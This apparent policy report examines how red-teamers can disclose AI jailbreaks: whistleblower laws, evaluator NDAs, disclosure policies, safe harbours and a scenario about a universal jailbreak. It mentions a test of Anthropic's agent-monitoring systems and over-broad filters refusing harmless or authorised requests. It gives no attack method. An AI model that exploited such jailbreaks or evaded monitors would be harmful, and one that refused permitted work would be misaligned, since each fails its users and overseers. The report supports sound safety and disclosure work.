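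New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state, but it has no whistleblower protection. New York workers have to rely on section 740 of the state's general labour law. This protects people who tell a public body about illegal activity or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, usually after trying to raise it with the employer. Unlike SB 53, section 740 covers individual independent contractors as well as employees. It forbids retaliation but doesn't expressly cancel an NDA, so a tester might still have to argue in court that the agreement can't stop her from reporting a danger.

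The European Union's rules cover the most people. Its Whistleblower Directive protects employees, self-employed workers, volunteers, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has a channel for anonymous reports. A person who reasonably believes she has to reveal confidential information to expose a breach is not liable for breaking an NDA, and a contract cannot take this protection away. The directive also allows her to go public if the authorities don't act, normally within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger.

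A red-teamer in Europe still has to connect the flaw to a breach of the law. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them adversarially and reduce serious risks, so leaving a known weapons jailbreak in place for months could well be a breach. The existence of a jailbreak alone probably isn't a breach, since no developer can prevent them all. A bounty hunter would also have to show that she found the flaw through her work, and it is less clear that taking part at weekends for a prize counts as work.

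The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would close much of the gap for contractors. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and no NDA could waive that right. It also covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability", but defines this as a weakness that could let someone steal the technology, so a jailbreak would have to qualify as a danger to the public for a report of it to be protected. The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January.

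The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects everyone, including bounty hunters as well as employees, from liability under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. A developer could still sue for breach of contract. American courts are often unwilling to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime, but a tester with no savings may not want to rely on that.

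| Law | Position in December 2026 | In-house red-teamer | Contractor | Bounty hunter or invited expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Yes, if she works on safety risks | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| New York, labour law section 740 | In force | Yes | Yes, if an individual | Doubtful |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the testing counts as work |
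| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill | Would be | Would be | Unclear |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | In force | Yes, against trade-secret claims | Yes, against trade-secret claims | Yes, against trade-secret claims |

Suppose a tester reports a biological-weapons jailbreak and the developer does nothing for four months. If she is an employee of the developer in California, she can probably take it to the attorney general. If she works for a supplier there, her best option is to ask a lawyer whether the developer has broken a law. The developer may have, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and she could then report the suspected breach confidentially. A contractor in Germany could report the delay to a regulator with much less legal risk than either tester in California, if she reasonably believed that it broke the AI Act.

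None of the American laws gives a red-teamer the right to tell a journalist about a jailbreak she has found. This is defensible, since an attorney general can investigate without spreading the method, but the public then depends on the attorney general to act on her report. California exempts such reports from its public-records law, and its attorney general will publish only anonymous, combined information about them each year, starting in 2027.

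### Evaluators inside the labs

All these laws depend on an individual taking a risk. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outsiders see problems for themselves. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a US law that would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their labs. The law would also let the government block training it considered too risky.

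Inside evaluators could deal with several of the problems described above. They could see whether a manager had shelved a red-teamer's report, ask the red-teamer about it directly, check whether a fix worked, and compare a system card with the findings behind it. The red-teamer wouldn't have to break her NDA or become a whistleblower, because the law would entitle the evaluators to the information.

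David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to the Axios story *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control. Large developers, including Amodei's company, can afford to host evaluators and write risk assessments, while a small competitor may struggle to. The objection is a good reason for limiting the rules to developers of the most powerful models, which already cost a great deal to train. It is a weaker reason for having no outside evaluators, since a company with something to hide would gain more from their absence.

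The evaluators' independence is a harder problem. Someone who works in a lab for months may come to share its view of which flaws matter, or may hope for a job there. Government evaluators would answer to politicians instead, and the White House's informal hold over the staff of the existing testing centre suggests this is a real danger. Evaluators would also add to the number of people who know how to defeat the safeguards, so developers could reasonably insist on security checks and strict NDAs.

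How much the public learned would depend on the evaluators' NDAs. If evaluators needed the developer's permission to publish anything, a regulator might hear that the developer had ignored a serious jailbreak while customers still read a favourable system card. A law could instead let developers remove prompts, dangerous answers and trade secrets from an evaluator's report, but let the evaluator publish the conclusion and say how much the developer had removed.

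## Disclosure rules that limit secrecy

Some evaluators already publish on similar terms, though no law requires it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, confidential data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's account, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it.

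METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published under the same terms, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

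These terms limit what a developer can hide, but they don't set a date for disclosing what is hidden. Other evaluators have focused on time limits.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warns developers early about serious flaws but normally publishes them afterwards. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, August 2026) sets out the rules and divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

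A reproducible weakness counts as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions. It must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must give malicious people meaningful help in doing concrete harm in the near term. It must also have a specific, feasible technical fix. A flaw that lets strangers read other people's chats would easily qualify, but a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users would not, because people disagree about how much flattery is too much and no attacker is involved.

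Most weaknesses in a model's safeguards don't qualify either. Transluce makes an exception for the few most severe ones, such as those that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This includes universal jailbreaks because they work on many kinds of requests. A tester may find one while asking for something fairly mild, but an attacker could use the same method to ask about pathogens.

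The condition that a fix be feasible is harder to meet for a universal jailbreak, but Transluce evidently thinks a developer can at least block a particular jailbreak, as Anthropic largely did with the one in Fable 5.

After telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days before disclosing it. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. The 60-day limit is within the 45 to 90 days that CERT/CC describes as normal for ordinary software. It doesn't apply to unreleased models, which many red-teamers under NDAs work on.

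If a vulnerability might also affect other AI systems, Transluce may send the details to their developers and to the platforms that host them. A participant in Anthropic's bounty would need the company's consent to do the same.

Transluce sets no fixed notice period for behavioural flaws, a term it uses broadly for problems such as deception, bad responses to a mental health crisis, and hate speech. Some of these flaws may therefore involve a user who is trying to make the model misbehave. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether silence would help or harm the public. On these criteria, a finding that a chatbot regularly recommends wrong drug doses would be a good candidate for quick publication.

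Some exceptions in Transluce's policy favour secrecy. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, such as instructions for a biological weapon, and may keep back some of the attack prompts to test a fix later. But it may also give no advance notice to a developer that offers researchers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against them.

The most important exception is for binding agreements. If Transluce signs an NDA to get privileged access to a model, it promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the NDA allows. The 60-day limit is therefore least reliable in confidential testing, where the developer has the most control.

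### AEF-1 and the right to publish

Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a network of evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff also contributed to the standard, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes as covering independence, access and transparency.

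As Transluce describes it, requirement 5.4 obliges an evaluator to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it for the vulnerabilities it finds in its independent evaluations. Before inviting an evaluator in, a developer can then check how long it will wait to disclose, and the public can notice if a promised disclosure never comes. But the requirement doesn't give evaluators a right to publish, and an evaluator could write a policy that defers to NDAs.

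In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to limit the scope of NDAs and leave evaluators in full control of their reports. Under these terms, evaluators could release both findings and evidence. Developers could remove material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

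This is a demand rather than a rule, and it goes further than the terms METR accepted, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. The time limit suits trade secrets better than biological-weapons instructions, which may never become safe to publish.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar proposal for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. It recommends a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The paper also mentions contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause could undermine the other disclosure rules, since a developer could withdraw whenever the findings were bad. It would do less damage if the evaluator could at least announce the withdrawal.

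In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR published a redacted account. This one case shows that a tester with deep access can publicly report embarrassing flaws, although Anthropic had volunteered for the test and may have been unusually willing to accept the results.

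An evaluator with a right to publish may still be reluctant to use it. AEF-1 forbids the developer to control the evaluator's organisation or finances, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that its checks miss many ordinary conflicts of interest. On the checklist, evaluators state whether their staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman points out that scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well. *PNAS*, for instance, asks about the previous 48 months.

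The forum could easily add a question about job offers. It would be harder to deal with another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that evaluators want the developer to invite them back. An evaluator might soften a report for that reason without being asked.

### Letting reviewers see what the public can't

If an evaluator publishes a conclusion but not the method, someone else needs to be able to check it. For example, Maple and colleagues published the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark's scoring rubric, its rules for what counts as a violation and the measured error rates of its automated judge. MLCommons withholds the attacks, the models' answers and the human annotations, but lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them under controlled conditions. So far one of its member organisations has reviewed how the attacks work.

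*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a similar system for NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Researchers would normally release the material behind a safety claim. If releasing it could enable misuse, a small confidential panel would review it instead. If even the panel couldn't see it, the researchers could still publish a more limited claim. Each paper would carry a label showing whether the material was released, reviewed by the panel, or withheld from both.

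A red-teamer's report could carry the same kind of label. The panel should be small because it lets more people know a dangerous method, but a few vetted reviewers pose much less risk than publication. Unlike a redacted report alone, the panel's approval gives readers some reason to believe a claim they can't test.

### Sharing among developers

Developers can also tell each other about flaws without telling the public. The main body for this is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of AI models.

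An agreement among developers to share vulnerabilities confidentially would be a good way to handle a universal jailbreak that works on several members' models. The companies already have security teams and lawyers, and they can bind each other to confidentiality. But outsiders have little way of knowing how well the agreement works. The FLARE-AI survey found few signs of sharing, perhaps because developers rarely share or because they do so discreetly.

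Models from developers outside the forum may have the same flaw, including open-weight models. Telling these developers is riskier if their security is weak. Those that release open-weight models can't change the copies people have already downloaded, but they could take the jailbreak into account when training their next model.

### Public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs both public and confidential red-teaming. Anyone can enter the contests in its public Arena. In October 2026 it began its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants try to hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web. The agents run in simulated environments where they can't do real damage.

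Models in the public Arena always have their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with safeguards removed, and it vets participants and requires NDAs there. This division is sensible because a model without safeguards might give dangerous answers to anyone who asked.

Even without an NDA, contest rules can restrict entrants from publishing a winning attack, and a sponsor may want time to fix the flaw. An entrant who hopes to write about her attack should check the rules before submitting it, particularly if she would need to show the prompt.

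Gray Swan gives contestants some recognition that doesn't depend on publishing their attacks. They can earn training certificates, and Gray Swan invites top performers to work on real tests. Kahn reports that the best red-teamer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Such a contestant can build a reputation in public contests before signing an NDA, which may make it easier to accept being unable to discuss later work.

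### Safe harbours

Outsiders who test a model without the developer's permission have no NDA, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Some researchers also fear that the company will never hire them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024) proposes that developers promise to protect researchers who act in good faith. About 350 researchers signed an open letter that year asking for similar protections.

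To qualify for the safe harbour, researchers would have to test only the models it covers, avoid harming users or the systems, respect strict privacy rules, and report flaws to the developer a set time before publishing them. Longpre argues that the developer could verify that researchers met these conditions, so the safe harbour wouldn't protect criminals. A criminal and a researcher can send exactly the same prompt, and the model would still be free to refuse it. The safe harbour protects the researcher from punishment afterwards, when the developer can see whether she reported what she found.

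A safe harbour protects only people who warn the developer before publishing, so it still imposes an embargo. It doesn't cancel an NDA a tester has already signed. It would limit secrecy mainly by giving researchers a safer alternative to signing one.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that developers not take legal action, publish a disclosure policy and let outsiders report flaws anonymously. Participants in a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal protection.

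Companies have been more willing to protect people they choose. Participants in Anthropic's bounty, for example, have to accept its confidentiality terms in return for protection.

The new European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. The standard isn't a law, though it may influence audits and purchasing. A company could also publish a clear policy on where to send reports without promising not to sue the people who send them.

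*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states, including some that had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the bills has a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an AI model, but they also create no new offences for researchers, because they regulate large developers.

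Disclose.io is concerned that the bills could indirectly hinder authorised security testing. Most of the bills require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, typically ones that kill or seriously injure more than 50 or 100 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. Authorised tests fall far below those thresholds, but a developer may respond by blocking anything that looks like hacking, including requests from a tester whose client has given permission. Disclose.io describes this as an inference and notes that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

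Connecticut's law handles authorised testing best. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed, so an authorised test doesn't count as a cyberattack. But the law doesn't stop a developer from treating the test as misuse.

These bills matter less to AI red-teamers than to people who use AI to test other software. The same legal pressure might also make a developer quicker to ban accounts that try to jailbreak its model, but the review isn't evidence that this has happened.

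### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a tester in a bounty run by Alder, an invented developer, finds a universal jailbreak on day 0 that also works on models from two competitors, Birch and Cedar. After learning of it, Alder needs 20 days to block it, Birch needs 40 and Cedar needs 150. Attackers find it on their own on day 200.

Under a permanent NDA, the tester tells Alder, which tells nobody else. Under a 90-day embargo, the tester tells all three developers at once and publishes the method on day 90. Under a rule that limits sharing to the developers, Alder sends Birch and Cedar the full report on day 0. Under a public summary rule, all three developers get the full report on day 0, and on day 90 the tester announces which models were affected and which are still vulnerable, but not how the jailbreak works.

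| Arrangement | Day | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Users | Regulators | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent NDA | 0 and 90 | Method | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| | 365 | Method | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Method |
| 90-day embargo | 0 | Method | Method | Method | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| | 90 and 365 | Method | Method | Method | Method | Method | Method |
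| Developers only | 0 and 90 | Method | Method | Method | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| | 365 | Method | Method | Method | Nothing | Nothing | Method, but it no longer works |
| Public summary | 0 | Method | Method | Method | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| | 90 | Method | Method | Method | Summary | Summary | Summary |
| | 365 | Method | Method | Method | Summary | Summary | Method, but it no longer works |

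The permanent NDA leads to the most exposure. Alder's model is safe from day 20, but attackers can use the jailbreak against both Birch and Cedar from day 200. If neither company notices the attacks, each will have been exposed for 165 days by the end of the year.

With the embargo, attackers get the method on day 90, which is 60 days before Cedar has a fix. Sharing among developers leaves no days when attackers can use the jailbreak, because all three developers block it before attackers find it on day 200. The public summary also leaves none, unless learning that Cedar is vulnerable helps attackers find the jailbreak sooner. If they find it on day 120, they can use it for 30 days.

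Sharing among developers does so well here partly because Cedar is assumed to work just as hard without a deadline. It might instead put off the fix for more than a year, which would give attackers 165 days to use the jailbreak against its model. If the threat of publication got Cedar to finish in 80 days, the embargo would also result in no exposed days.

The result also depends on when the attackers find the jailbreak, as in the earlier model of exposure. If they found it on day 60, they could use it against Cedar for 90 days under any arrangement that told Cedar on day 0. Under the permanent NDA, they could use it against both Birch and Cedar for 305 days. In both cases, most of the harm from the NDA comes from not telling the two competitors.

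### When the deadline comes without a fix

Cedar would reasonably object to publication on day 90, because it has been working on the problem and its users would suffer if the method came out 60 days too early. CERT/CC recommends treating the period in a disclosure policy as the start of a negotiation rather than a hard deadline, and Transluce allows an extension for developers who are making an effort.

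A developer that gets an extension for each difficulty can always find another. The tester could instead publish a summary on the original date and delay only the method. That would keep some pressure on Cedar, the developer, and let its customers decide whether to wait. If naming Cedar would attract too many attackers, the tester could give the full details to a regulator and leave the name out of the public version until the fix was ready.

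Deadlines are hardest to apply to jailbreaks that may never have a reliable fix. Transluce's 60-day limit covers only flaws with a feasible fix, so it seems to exclude these jailbreaks. Transluce would then decide case by case whether to warn the developer, and could withhold the dangerous details indefinitely. Withholding them is probably right for a biological-weapons jailbreak, but that outcome would depend on Transluce's judgement rather than the deadline. The policy dates only from August 2026, so there is little evidence of how Transluce uses this discretion.

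Deadlines can also lead to bad fixes. A developer in a hurry may install a filter that blocks many harmless requests, a problem that Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 had to some extent. Users might accept such a filter for a few weeks if the jailbreak was serious, but it would not be justified for a minor one.

Developers also choose which evaluators to invite. An evaluator that insists on publishing after 60 days may lose work to one that accepts a permanent NDA, and Transluce's exception for binding agreements may reflect this pressure. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Developers could still choose auditors with easier terms. A shared standard would help only if it limited the NDAs evaluators could sign and enough evaluators refused to work without it.
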